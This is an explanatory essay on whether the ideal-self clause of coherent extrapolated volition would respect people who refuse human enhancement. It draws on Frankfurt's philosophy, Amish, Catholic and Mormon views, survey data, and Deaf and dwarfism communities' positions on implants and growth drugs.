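# Would "were more the people we wished we were" preserve refusals of human enhancement?

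## What the clause says and whom it concerns

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a superintelligent machine should act on what humans would want if they knew more, thought better and were closer to their own ideals, wherever those wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The condition about ideals, referred to below as the ideal-self clause, reads "were more the people we wished we were".

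It is hard to say what the clause means for people who turn down enhancement. Enhancement is a technical change to body or mind that raises a capacity above what the person would otherwise have and does not cure a disease. Suppose Ruth belongs to a plain-living church, and a clinic offers her a memory implant that would let her remember every page she reads and every name she hears. She would quite like that, since forgetting names embarrasses her, but she declines because she does not want to be someone who would take it.

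A machine now has to act on Ruth's extrapolated wish. It might leave her memory alone, since the woman she wishes to be refuses the implant. Or it might conclude that this woman is also attentive to her neighbours, would remember their names, and would come to see the implant as a decent way to do so. The wording of the clause, taken alone, fits either conclusion.

### The formula

Yudkowsky begins by distinguishing what people choose from what they want. Fred must pick one of two boxes, and he wants the diamond that one of them holds. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's usage, is box B. Extrapolated volition extends this idea to what a person would want if they were improved in stated ways.

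Yudkowsky described the ideal form of the procedure as a set of upgrades to someone's mind, such as adding knowledge, giving the person a year to think, or letting them grow up for another fifty years. The machine would model the mind in enough detail to predict how these upgrades would change it, without anyone performing them on the real person.

The formula has eight parts, which Yudkowsky offered as poetry and then glossed one by one:

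- "Knew more": Fred, once he knows where the diamond is, asks for box B.
- "Thought faster": someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, find a simpler way and prefer it.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": people have parts of themselves that they would change if they could, and the extrapolation takes those changes into account.
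- "Had grown up farther together": people mature among other people, so the extrapolation includes their influence on one another. It does not predict the person who would emerge from years alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where the future turns on choices that people have not yet made, the machine leaves the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the machine looks for agreement, and a strong, clear wish of a few can outweigh a weak, confused wish of many.
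- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": the machine leaves out those desires that the person would want it to leave out.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

Combining the wishes of billions of people is a separate problem. Extrapolating even one person's wish is difficult, and only the first four parts alter the person.

Ruth might already object to "thought faster". Yudkowsky extended the phrase to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. So the machine predicts the opinion of a Ruth who has something like the enhanced mind that the real Ruth turned down. The real Ruth is not enhanced, but her refusal now has to be acceptable to this enhanced version of her.

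### Fred, Steve and the wish to be better

Yudkowsky's reason for adding the ideal-self clause is that any given human is "inconsistent under reflection". People want things that they would rather not want. His illustration again uses Fred, who in the easy version has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man called Steve, while consciously holding that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred. (Yudkowsky adds that he would refuse to kill Steve in any case. He wants to know only whether the killing could count as help to Fred.)

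In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts other people and needs stopping. The machine looks into Fred's mind, which no human helper could do, and finds that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that the talk of protecting others is rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become one day a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It predicts that this hope will deepen over the years, even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth. When the machine predicts a Fred with less hatred, that Fred rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is no part of Fred's volition.

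Fred already holds the rule against hatred that condemns the killing, though he breaks it without noticing, so nobody else has to supply it. His aspiration came with a false picture of the world that included celestial beings. The machine checks whether he would still hold the aspiration without those false beliefs, rather than discarding it because of them. Ruth's refusal may be tied to doctrine in much the same way, so whether it is preserved may depend largely on whether she would still refuse without the doctrine.

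Fred's example cannot settle Ruth's case. Fred's decision goes against his ideal, and the clause gives priority to the ideal. Ruth, however, sees her decision as expressing her ideal. If anything in her corresponds to Fred's hatred, it is her liking for a better memory.

Yudkowsky sums up the clause by distinguishing "human", which is what people are, from "humane", which is what people, being human, wish they were. "Humane" suggests kindness, and so do some of his examples, such as a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City who might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. One could suspect that the clause has a particular ideal built into it. If so, a person whose ideal is plainness or obedience would get less from it than a person whose ideal is compassion.

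The text mostly contradicts that suspicion. Yudkowsky asks how a machine could know what counts as "wiser" except by looking at the person's own judgement of wisdom. He guesses that a majority of people yearn to be better, but calls his grounds for the guess worthless. When he considers that most people might turn out not to be nice even after extrapolation, he still refuses to tilt the procedure toward niceness. He also lists among the present rules of life that people age, weaken, lose neurons and die, and says he would prefer the opposite. He plainly favours enhancement, but he designed the proposal so that his tastes would not decide the outcome. Under that design, a person's ideal self is who they wish to be by their own standards, so Ruth's ideal self depends on Ruth's standards.

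### Distance, muddle and spread

An extrapolation can go wrong, or go so far that the person would no longer recognize it as their own. Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures of this, which he expected to replace with something better.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they now are. The scale starts from the actual decision. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve here, though he thinks people who routinely modified their own minds would consider the distance short. At long distance, the person would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's example is a far-future self that places enormous value on cheesecake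 for reasons nobody alive could follow.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone who would not want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if they didn't, has a muddled wish. Stubbornness alone is not muddle. Fred is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B but would be bewildered and angry to find box A empty. If Ruth refuses to discuss the implant but would be at peace with her choice forty years later, she is firm rather than muddled.

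Spread is unpredictability. If the best forecast gives a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, that wish has spread. The ideal-self clause can increase or reduce spread. Hundreds of smaller choices depend on what kind of person someone wants to be, so they become easier to predict once that is settled and harder to predict if it is not. If Ruth is privately unsure whether she will stay in her church, her wish about the implant has spread, however firmly she declines it today.

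These measures affect how much the machine may do on the basis of an extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky warns that extrapolating someone's wish to be better may add a lot of distance, and he holds that distance should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that". So if a remote and barely intelligible future Ruth favoured the implant, the machine would have little reason to fit it. Later in the same essay, however, he made the rules containing this asymmetry optional and said the first version of the system might lack them, so someone who refuses enhancement cannot rely on them with much confidence.

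Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit for ordinary human helpers. He held that a person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running others' lives for them in the name of their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Under this rule, Ruth's neighbours would have to accept her refusal. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence needed different precautions, and he did not apply the rule to it.

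### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) supplied the standard philosophical vocabulary for the structure of the Fred and Steve example. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Ruth's wish for a better memory is first-order, and her wish not to want one is second-order.

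Frankfurt calls some second-order desires second-order volitions. These are wishes that a certain desire be the one that actually moves a person to act. (Yudkowsky uses "volition" differently.) A doctor who treats addicts may want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. He calls a creature a wanton if it has desires but does not care which of them moves it to act, however cleverly it reasons about getting what it wants.

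Two addicts show the difference. Both crave the drug and always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to abstain. By siding with that wish he identifies with it, making it "more truly his own", and withdraws from the craving. He can then meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The other addict is a wanton, and it never occurs to him to take a side. Like the first addict, Ruth has taken a side, but the desire she stands behind is the one that moves her.

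So far the ideal-self clause and Frankfurt's account agree. Fred does not stand behind his repressed urge to kill Steve. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, describes a starker case, a father seized out of nowhere by a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt holds that the desire gives the father no reason at all, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh, because he does not identify with it.

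The clause goes further than Frankfurt's test, which concerns where a person stands now. In the harder version of Yudkowsky's example, Fred does stand behind his decision, but under a false account of his motives. The machine sets the decision aside because he would disown it if he saw himself more clearly and hated less. Predicted identification thus replaces actual identification. This leaves Ruth less secure, because her present commitment becomes evidence of what somebody else, a better Ruth, would decide.

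The clause also covers more than desires. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), who admire Frankfurt's work, object in *Desires and Beliefs* that his original account does not readily generalise, since one can also ask whether a belief, or a whole view of things, is a person's own. In Frankfurt's later lectures, a person also identifies with attitudes and dispositions, and may look at the sort of person she is and want to stay that way. An ideal self includes all of this, along with habits, company and a way of living. When Ruth says that she does not want to be someone who would take the implant, she may have in mind a life in which people forget things and remind one another, and a wish not to want the implant is a small part of that.

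Frankfurt also holds that people can want a desire to move them only if they already have that desire. The clause has no such limit, so it would count a timid man's wish to be brave even if he has hardly a brave impulse in him. It therefore covers more aspirations than Frankfurt's account does, but it also leaves whoever does the extrapolating far more to fill in.

Neither account requires the ideal to be a moral one. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions on any grounds, even capriciously and with no serious thought about what is at stake. That helps to show that Ruth's refusal is her own, but not that it is wise.

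### Which refusals are at issue

People refuse implants for many reasons, and most of these don't involve the ideal-self clause. One person may fear that the surgery will damage her brain. Another may be unable to spare the money or the weeks of recovery, or may think the company that makes the device will read his memories and sell them. Like Fred's guess about the boxes, these refusals depend on facts the person may have wrong. If the surgery is safe, the frightened patient is making Fred's mistake of choosing box A, and "knew more" already corrects her. More knowledge would confirm the man's suspicion if the company does sell memories.

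In an identity-based refusal, the person declines because accepting would betray who she is or wishes to be. The simplest way to detect one is to imagine the other grounds removed, so that the implant is safe, free, reversible and made by people she trusts, and see whether she still says no, as Ruth does.

People refuse enhancement for mixed reasons. A member of a strict community may decline partly because she shares its ideal and partly because she would lose family and friends if she accepted, and she may not know how much each reason contributes. A refusal based on the belief that God forbids implants is hard to classify, because the belief is partly a factual claim that more knowledge could in principle bear on and partly a statement of the kind of person the believer is trying to be. The boundary between enhancement and treatment is also unclear and disputed. If Ruth develops dementia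 at eighty, the same device becomes a treatment, and many people who would refuse the enhancement would accept the treatment.

Not everyone who refuses enhancement on grounds of identity is religious. A secular person may think that forgetting is part of how she forgives people, and want to keep forgetting.

### The standing of the proposal

Yudkowsky presented the 2004 text as provisional. He opened by predicting that it would be out of date within weeks, then added that this had happened in two days. Partway through, he called the essay "already obsolete" because he had confused a starting procedure for working out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. His correction moved several rules from the procedure to the description but left the ideal-self clause in the procedure.

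Yudkowsky kept CEV but came to treat it as a distant goal. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a wiki of technical explanations, rewords the ideal-self clause in terms of self-knowledge and self-control. It presents CEV as the ideal use of a superintelligence for people who are "extremely confident" that they can align one, but a bad target for a first attempt. On this view, the first system should carry out a limited task, because a machine pursuing CEV would act autonomously on an open-ended task, and even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV was probably not a good thing for people of present-day intelligence to try to implement at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

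*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI to human aspirations rather than human flaws, still uses CEV as a point of reference. Like CEV, it replaces what people currently choose with an idealised target. But it objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that only what idealised people would want counts as correct. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, a machine following CEV would deceive. The paper therefore sets a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish can override. Above the floor, it defers to pluralism instead of guessing at humanity's final values. The floor would stop a machine from lying to Ruth about the implant, but it does not settle whether she would want one.

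Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing without imposing one idealised conception of the good life, since what makes a life good may vary with culture, personal development and circumstance. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Under consented guidance, Ruth could ask a system to help her keep her resolve when the clinic calls again. Under CEV, the machine works out, without asking her, what her higher-order goals are or would become.

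## Religious and traditional communities that decline enhancement

Ruth's church is invented, but churches like it exist, and many people who live ordinary modern lives belong to religious bodies that object to enhancement. How the ideal-self clause would treat them depends partly on whether refusing is part of their ideal or only a means to it. Suppose Ruth turns down the implant because she wants to be humble and thinks it would make her proud. A machine might find that it would not make her proud, and she would then lose that reason to refuse. If refusing is part of how she wants to live, a better implant would not change her answer. The outcome also depends on how far her ideal rests on claims about God or human nature that could turn out false, because under "knew more" the machine corrects her beliefs too.

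### The Amish

The Amish are a Christian people, living mostly in the rural United States, who limit their use of cars, mains electricity and television. They belong to the Anabaptist tradition, which baptizes only people old enough to choose it. Their churches still decide about technologies one at a time, though outsiders often suppose that the Amish picked a date and refused everything invented afterwards.

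The local church district makes these decisions. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Nolt describes a district as sixteen to twenty households, typically with a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Twice a year, before communion, the members review their Ordnung (German for "order"), the church's agreed rules, including which technologies members may own and use. A bishop can affect the pace of change but cannot decide for the church. Elizabethtown College, which has an Amish studies programme, describes a somewhat larger role for the leaders, who update the rules as new issues arise, usually with input from members.

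Jameson Wetmore, a scholar of how the Amish handle technology, gave UnHerd the hypothetical example of a chainsaw. A man who is fed up with axes might start using one. He may get stern looks from his neighbours, but no rule forbids it. At the next six-monthly review, the members discuss whether they want people using chainsaws. By then they have seen the tool in use for some months, so they know more than if they had ruled on it in advance.

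They also expect more of a technology than harmlessness. According to Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, the Amish require every technology to reinforce their tradition and religion, and they choose those that promote humility, equality and simplicity. They rejected the car because of its speed, its glamour and the personal expression it allows. Some of the resulting rules look arbitrary to outsiders because members care about how a tool affects their life together, which depends on where and how it is used. MIT Technology Review reports that bishops have generally permitted electrical inverters in Amish shops, so that a cash register can run off a 12-volt battery. Inverters still worry the Amish because the same current could power a television or a computer, according to Peaceful Societies' summary of Wetmore's article. Nolt writes that a district that bars a woodworker from using power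 tools in his home shop may let a contractor use more equipment on houses he builds for outsiders.

The rules reflect a virtue that the Amish call Gelassenheit, which MIT Technology Review defines as yielding to God's will as manifested in the community's leadership. It shapes their schooling, which is meant to discourage pride and competitiveness, and their clothes. An Amish woman's cape and apron show that she submits to a shared order, whereas other Americans often dress to express their tastes. This ideal fits awkwardly into a formula about what a person wishes, because someone who holds it wishes, among other things, that her own wishes should not settle the matter.

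Memory implants for healthy people are not yet available, so Amish districts have not had to rule on them. Judging from Wetmore's account, a device that let one child remember every page would probably conflict with both equality and humility, because it would set her above her classmates. Districts might be more open to a midwife who wanted to remember every mother's history. The Amish probably would not object merely because the device changes the body, since they use modern medical care and, according to MIT Technology Review, encourage scientific study of their own genetic diseases.

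The Amish give two accounts of why they refuse things. One man whom Wetmore quotes thinks that the more machinery his people have, the more they are "drawn into the swirl of the world, and away from the simplicity of Christ". He values closeness to Christ, predicts that machines will weaken it, and so sees refusal as protection. Amish church and business leaders have likewise told researchers that going without certain technologies preserves their religious values and keeps individuals socially and spiritually healthy.

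Scholars dispute this prediction. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* describes a 2017 article in which the psychologist Charles Jantzi leaned towards the view that social media would eventually undermine Amish values, even though the Amish had a long record of taming new technologies. The communication scholar Ems, who writes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that she began studying the Amish in 2012, is more hopeful in her book on their use of digital devices. If she is right, some of the present caution is unnecessary by the Amish's own standards. A machine that "knew more" would presumably know which scholar is right, and a refusal that rested only on Jantzi's forecast would survive only if the forecast were correct.

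An Amishman who spoke at a conference in 2013 gave the other account. He said the Ordnung "really isn't for our benefit" and is an act of service to the Creator, according to Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference*. Keeping the rules is then something like worship, so no forecast about technology can show it to be pointless. But his case depends much more on theology. He reasoned that human beings are communal because God, who is himself a community (the Trinity), created them in his image. If there is no such God, nobody receives the service. Many Amish would probably say that both accounts are true, in which case the refusal might survive even if one of them failed.

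Amish children are not yet members of the church. Young people decide whether to join, and some first spend a few years trying out cars and computers, a period called rumspringa ("running around"). Those who join promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung, and according to Elizabethtown College, they clearly understand that breaking the vow brings church discipline and perhaps excommunication. In Frankfurt's terms, a young woman who has driven a car, liked it and joined anyway may still have the first-order desire to drive, but she has publicly sided against it, more explicitly than most people ever do with their desires.

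A girl may decide to join because the ideal attracts those who know it well, or because leaving is very hard. Fear of excommunication cannot be the whole explanation, since someone who never takes the vow cannot be excommunicated for breaking it. But a girl who stays out may lose touch with many of the people she grew up with, and her parents have been preparing her for the choice since she was born.

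Amish people promise at baptism to obey rules that their district revises, and the promise does not mention implants. If Ruth were Amish and her district forbade the implant, she would refuse it. If the district changed its mind two years later, she could accept it without betraying anything. Her ideal self yields to the community, so what that self would do about implants depends on her neighbours. A machine that modelled Ruth alone would miss most of what determines her choice. For her, "had grown up farther together" may matter more than "were more the people we wished we were".

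### Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has nothing like the Ordnung for household technology, and it runs hospitals and universities, so its objections to enhancement are more general. The fullest recent statement of them is *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) by the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that works under the Vatican's doctrinal office. The commission's members approved the text unanimously, and the office's head authorised publication with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The text offers principles for judging new technologies rather than a list of permitted and forbidden devices.

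The theologians define enhancement as technologies for improving physical, cognitive or sensory abilities "beyond what is considered normal or average". This covers Ruth's implant, advanced prostheses, performance drugs for athletes and soldiers, and even techniques of artificial fertilisation. They do not condemn all of this as such. They ask how far people may enhance themselves while keeping the good of the human being as the goal, and they answer that any improvement must balance what is technically possible against what is "humanly sensible". They welcome early diagnosis and better treatment, and they warn against resigning oneself to every limitation and fragility of life. A Catholic who refuses an implant on the ground that limits are good in themselves therefore goes further than they do.

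The theologians' main target is transhumanism, the movement which holds that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. They think it begins from a negative judgement on the human condition, and they doubt that "resentment" of real life is a good starting point, though they exempt the struggle against unjust conditions. They see in it a perfectionism that accepts people only if they become more perfect, so that some might come to seem superfluous. They fear a division between an equipped, superior humanity and a primitive one, with no clear account of who would decide which people belong to which. The theologians also ask what would become of hospitals, schools and other institutions that grew out of shared needs if people no longer had those needs in common. Finally, they object that transhumanists treat the body as imperfect material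 and the person as a bundle of sensations or "optimised projects".

They contrast this with an ideal of the person who receives her life as a gift and makes something of it. In their account, identity is both given and a task. Nobody is born finished, and nobody should simply conform to the roles that others lay down for her. They compare forming an identity to sewing a tailor-made suit rather than putting on a ready-made uniform. But she begins from a body she did not design, and they quote earlier papal teaching that people should accept and respect their humanity "as it was created". They extend this cautiously to disability, writing that God does not directly will congenital disabilities as such, but that disability can be an opportunity for good, wisdom and beauty, and can form an inescapable part of who a disabled person is.

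The Catholic ideal thus includes accepting the body as a gift, but it doesn't include refusing any particular enhancement. Most of the objections concern motives and social effects. A woman who takes a memory implant because she despises her forgetful self is doing what the theologians warn against. A nurse who takes one to remember her patients is a much harder case, and the theologians' principles allow Catholics to disagree about her. If Ruth were Catholic, she could appeal to church teaching for the spirit of her refusal, but to show that she must refuse, she would need something more personal, such as a conviction about her own calling.

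Some of these objections depend on God more than others. An atheist could share the worry about two classes of human beings and ask the same question about resentment. But the idea of the body as a gift implies a giver, and the claim that an immortal soul gives a person her form also depends on God. From that claim, the theologians conclude that transhumanists can neither achieve nor surpass the transcendence people already have. If the claim is true, the promise of enhancement is partly empty, but if it is false, a large part of the case against enhancement fails.

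The International Theological Commission also denies the assumption in Yudkowsky's ideal-self clause that a person's own standards settle who her ideal self is. It criticises the claim to "absolute self-determination" and writes that people's ability to give themselves an identity is not infallible. It holds that each person has a unique name that God knows, and that she finds out who she is by answering a call. A Catholic who accepts this can still have an ideal self in Yudkowsky's sense. Her ideal is to become the person God calls her to be, and she admits that she may have misheard the call. To extrapolate that wish, a machine would have to work out whether God calls anyone, and to what.

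### A religious case for enhancement

The Catholic theologians think human beings should change. They expect people to share in the life of God, and they title their conclusion "The gift of divinisation as true humanisation". Some Mormons have a rather different form of that hope and draw the opposite conclusion about technology.

The founders of the Mormon Transhumanist Association came across transhumanist ideas in the early 2000s and were struck by the parallels with their own tradition, in which people have the potential to become gods. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *What Is Mormon Transhumanism*, people should use every resource at their disposal to improve themselves and the world until they achieve godliness. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder, put the case as an argument, which The Good Men Project's *If you’re a Mormon, you should be a transhumanist* reproduces:

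- God wants people to use ordained means to take part in God's work.
- Science and technology are among the ordained means.
- God's work is to help one another attain godhood.
- A glorified, immortal body is an essential attribute of godhood.

Cannon concludes that God wants humankind to use science and technology to attain godhood and such a body, and he calls this a religious mandate. The weak point is that his argument places science and technology only "among" the means God ordained. If prayer and charity are also ordained means, a Mormon could take part in God's work without having an implant. The argument therefore makes enhancement welcome but not a duty for each person. All four premises are also claims about God, so this case for enhancement is at least as open to correction under the "knew more" condition as the Amish and Catholic cases against it.

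The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *What Is the Purpose of Mormon Transhumanism* treats enhancement as a means. It describes scientific knowledge and technological power as "among the means ordained of God" for the exaltation of human beings, and the hopes it lists include immortality and resurrection. Someone who valued technology only as a means to these ends would lose interest in it if she learned that God would raise the dead without human help.

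The Mormon Transhumanist Association does not rule out refusing enhancement either. In its *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation*, members seek the exaltation of individuals and their bodies "according to their wills, desires, and laws". That wording seems to cover a plain-living woman's will and her church's laws, although members also feel a duty to persuade others to use science and technology as they do.

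The association does not speak for Mormons in general. Technoccult's *Mormon Transhumanist Association* (2011) reproduces its description of itself as neither a religious organisation nor affiliated with one. People who are not Mormons can join if they broadly support its principles. Its existence shows only that a person can hold a demanding religious ideal and want the implant because of it. A machine given only the information that someone longs to be closer to God could not infer whether she would accept one.

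### What surveys measure

Surveys find that religious people object to enhancement more often than others. The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* (2022), which reports a November 2021 survey of 5,107 American adults from a national panel. For each technology, respondents chose one of two views: that its widespread use was "meddling with nature" and crossed a line people should respect, or that it was another way humans try to improve themselves. Pew counted people as highly committed if they attended services at least weekly, prayed daily and called religion very important in their lives, and as low in commitment if they seldom or never attended or prayed and gave religion little importance.

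Among people with high religious commitment, 81% thought that brain chips for processing information faster and more accurately would cross a line, compared with 50% of those with low commitment. On editing babies' genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, 72% of the highly committed thought it would cross a line, while 64% of those with low commitment saw it as another way for people to better themselves. But the highly committed split almost evenly, 48% to 50%, on robotic exoskeletons that make manual workers stronger.

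These figures suggest that religion strengthens an unease many people already feel, since half of the least religious also objected to the chips. Respondents also do not seem to have simply accepted cures and rejected enhancements. Most highly religious people objected to gene editing even though Pew's question was about preventing disease, yet half of them accepted an exoskeleton that raises strength far above normal. Perhaps it matters to them that a worker can take an exoskeleton off at the end of the day, though Pew did not ask about this.

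For a newer survey, reported in *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, Muhsin, Akbar and colleagues (2026) questioned 575 Muslim undergraduates at the International Islamic University Malaysia between January and March 2025. They asked whether it is OK to use an implant such as a microchip "to make someone smarter, even if they don't have any medical problems", giving better memory as an example. About 75% disagreed or strongly disagreed, 14.5% were neutral and 10% agreed. Fewer opposed editing an embryo's genes to improve traits like intelligence (69%) or choosing embryos by such traits (55%). The students were volunteers at a university that builds Islamic teaching into its courses, and the researchers briefed them on the ethical and legal issues in Islam before they answered. Muhsin and colleagues warn against generalising from them to other Malaysian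 Muslims.

The students' written comments come closer to giving reasons. One wrote that God created humans perfect, and another that God forbids any action that changes his creation. An engineering student opposed the chip because she wanted people to live according to *fitrah*, the natural disposition of humankind in Islamic thought. Her answer combines an ideal of how to be human with a claim about what human nature is. Some respondents may regard the prohibition as specific to Muslims, since 64.5% thought it would be fair for the government to ban some of these technologies for Muslims while permitting them to others. Someone who thought brain chips wrong for everybody would have less reason to accept that arrangement, though she might accept it as the best she could get.

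Neither survey measures identity-based refusal. Pew asked about widespread use across society, and the Malaysian researchers asked whether the technologies were acceptable. Ruth might think brain chips are acceptable for other people and still refuse one. A man who told Pew that they cross a line might get one once his colleagues had. To find people like Ruth, a researcher would have to ask whether they would still refuse if risk, cost and their church's disapproval were removed.

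*God or the Machine* (2026) shows that researchers can study the reasons for disapproval in this way, although its subject is artificial intelligence. In one of its two studies, 411 religious Americans answered questions about seeing AI as a threat, their belief that God created humans in his image, and their aversion to "playing God". Stronger religiosity was linked to more negative attitudes toward AI, and the researchers suggest that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may shape the connection.

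Some evidence also suggests that belonging to a religion matters less than what a person believes. In 2023 researchers asked 4,939 American adults about genomic medicine, which covers genetic testing, genome editing, stem cells and mRNA vaccines. After adjustment for age, education, politics and similar factors, average support on a seven-point scale ranged only from 5.22 among evangelical Protestants to 5.71 among atheists, and opinions varied widely within each group. Among religious respondents, accepting evolution was the strongest predictor of support. Most of these techniques are treatments, so the finding may not carry over to memory implants. If it does, some religious opposition depends on a belief about how humans came to exist, and the "knew more" clause would apply to that belief regardless of how the ideal-self clause treated the person's ideals.

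## People who value their own limits

Many people with no religious reason would also turn down an added ability, and some of the plainest testimony comes from disabled people. Elizabeth Barnes's *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009) quotes three women. Mary Duffy, a performance artist born without arms, felt even in front of staring strangers that "my body was the way it was supposed to be". The lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson wrote that disabled people take "constraints no one would choose" and build satisfying lives within them. Rebecca Atkinson, who was slowly losing her sight, was inclined to refuse an experimental therapy that might have restored it, and concluded that a blind life differs from a sighted one but is "not lesser".

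All three women might refuse a cure, but their words support the refusal in different ways. Duffy values the limit itself, or at least the body that has it. Johnson values a life she built around a limit, but grants that nobody would have picked the limit. Atkinson compares two kinds of life and ranks neither above the other. Barnes reads all three as claiming that disability has benefited them overall, but Duffy and Johnson claim less than that in the passages she quotes.

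A machine trying to work out what each woman would want would need to account for the differences between their views. If Duffy's ideal self has no arms, new arms would take her further from it. A cure that left Johnson's work, friends and pleasures intact would remove nothing she praises in that sentence, though elsewhere she praises the pleasure of zooming through muggy streets in a power chair. And if blindness and sight are equally good, that alone gives Atkinson no reason to choose either.

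Doctors usually call the interventions in these cases treatments, and enhancement, as defined earlier, excludes curing disease. The cases are still relevant because many of the people who refuse deny that they have a disease. If they are right, a device that lets a deaf person hear raises a capacity without curing anything, just as Ruth's memory implant would. Nobody has yet had to refuse a memory implant, but Deaf people have faced real offers for decades, and people with dwarfism for years. They also face a pressure that Ruth does not, because they are refusing to become like most people, while she already is.

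### Deafness and dwarfism

A cochlear implant bypasses the inner ear and gives a deaf person some hearing. In June 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a manufacturer to market one for children aged two to seventeen, after a submission covering 200 implanted children. The National Association of the Deaf's *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991) condemned the decision, arguing that nobody had shown a material benefit for children who became deaf early. It complained that the FDA had formally consulted ear specialists, manufacturers and parents but no deaf organisations. It also objected to the surgery in principle, as invasive technology used "not for life saving but for putative life enhancement".

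That objection rests on the claim that deaf people are a linguistic and cultural minority. The association reasoned that a society should not alter a child's biology to move the child from a minority into the majority, even if doing so would lighten the child's burdens. Better devices could answer the complaint about evidence but not this argument, because the association already granted that the child might have an easier life.

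Events in 2026 came close to testing the point. On 23 April Regeneron announced that the FDA had approved its gene therapy for a rare inherited form of deafness, the first of its kind. According to Live Science's *'A landmark moment for the field'*, 16 of 20 trial participants heard better within six months, another did within a year, and some could hear whispers. Two weeks later the National Association of the Deaf's *Standing Our Ground* (2026) accepted gene therapy for serious and life-threatening conditions but opposed using it "to alter hearing status or eliminate Deaf identity". The association described being Deaf as a form of human diversity, with a community rooted in American Sign Language, and blamed the difficulties of Deaf life on barriers to access rather than biology. It did not argue that such therapies fail.

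In that statement, the association values a language and a community that deafness made possible, but it never claims that not hearing is good in itself. Hearing children of deaf parents often grow up signing, so a person could in principle gain hearing and keep the language. It is harder to predict whether she would still belong to the community, and that would depend partly on how other Deaf people received her. For some Deaf people, though, deafness is surely more than their way into the community, and they would feel its loss even if they kept all their friends.

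Much of the dispute over cochlear implants concerns children. The Canadian Association of the Deaf states that it has no concern with autonomous deaf adults who choose implants, and that these may help some people, particularly those who lost their hearing later in life. The ideal-self clause is hard to apply to a two-year-old, who has no wish yet about who to be. Her parents and the Deaf associations are both guessing at a wish she may form. A Deaf adult who declines an implant for herself is much closer to Ruth. The National Association of the Deaf asserted in 1991 that deaf adults "overwhelmingly decline" implants, but it gave no figures, and some of those adults may have declined because they doubted that the implants worked.

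The dispute over vosoritide, a drug for achondroplasia, the most common genetic form of dwarfism, is similar. Serena Solomon reported for the New York Times on a trial in which children taking it grew at nearly the rate of children without the condition. *A new treatment promises to make little people taller* (2019) reports that some people with dwarfism saw the drug as an effort to eliminate their community, while others wished it had existed when they were young. About 80% of babies with achondroplasia have parents of average height, so parents who know nothing of dwarf pride would often decide whether to use it.

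After the FDA approved Voxzogo in 2021, Little People of America, the largest American organisation of people with dwarfism, set out its view in *LPA's Position Statement Regarding Biomarin's Voxzogo*. The organisation supports research on spinal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal), sleep apnoea and the need for corrective surgery. It objects to a drug aimed at growth because it attributes the problems of being short mainly to inaccessible buildings and discrimination, and it wants people to regard height as part of human diversity. It also respects whatever families and individuals choose.

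The two strands of this position would fare differently under extrapolation. If buildings and prejudice cause the disadvantages of being short, a person who wants an easier life has reason to change the buildings first, and someone could hold that view without valuing being short. Dwarf pride goes further, since a woman who is proud of being a little person might want to stay one even in a city where every counter was at the right height.

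### Disability as mere difference

Barnes's *The Minority Body* (2016) gives the most thorough defence of the view that disability does not in itself make people worse off, though it deals only with physical disability. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains her position by imagining a society with no prejudice against disabled people and ideal accommodations for them. On a bad-difference view, disability would still tend to lower people's well-being there, while on Barnes's mere-difference view it would tend neither to lower nor to raise it. Barnes holds that disability is neutral in itself but can help or harm a particular person, depending on what else is in her life.

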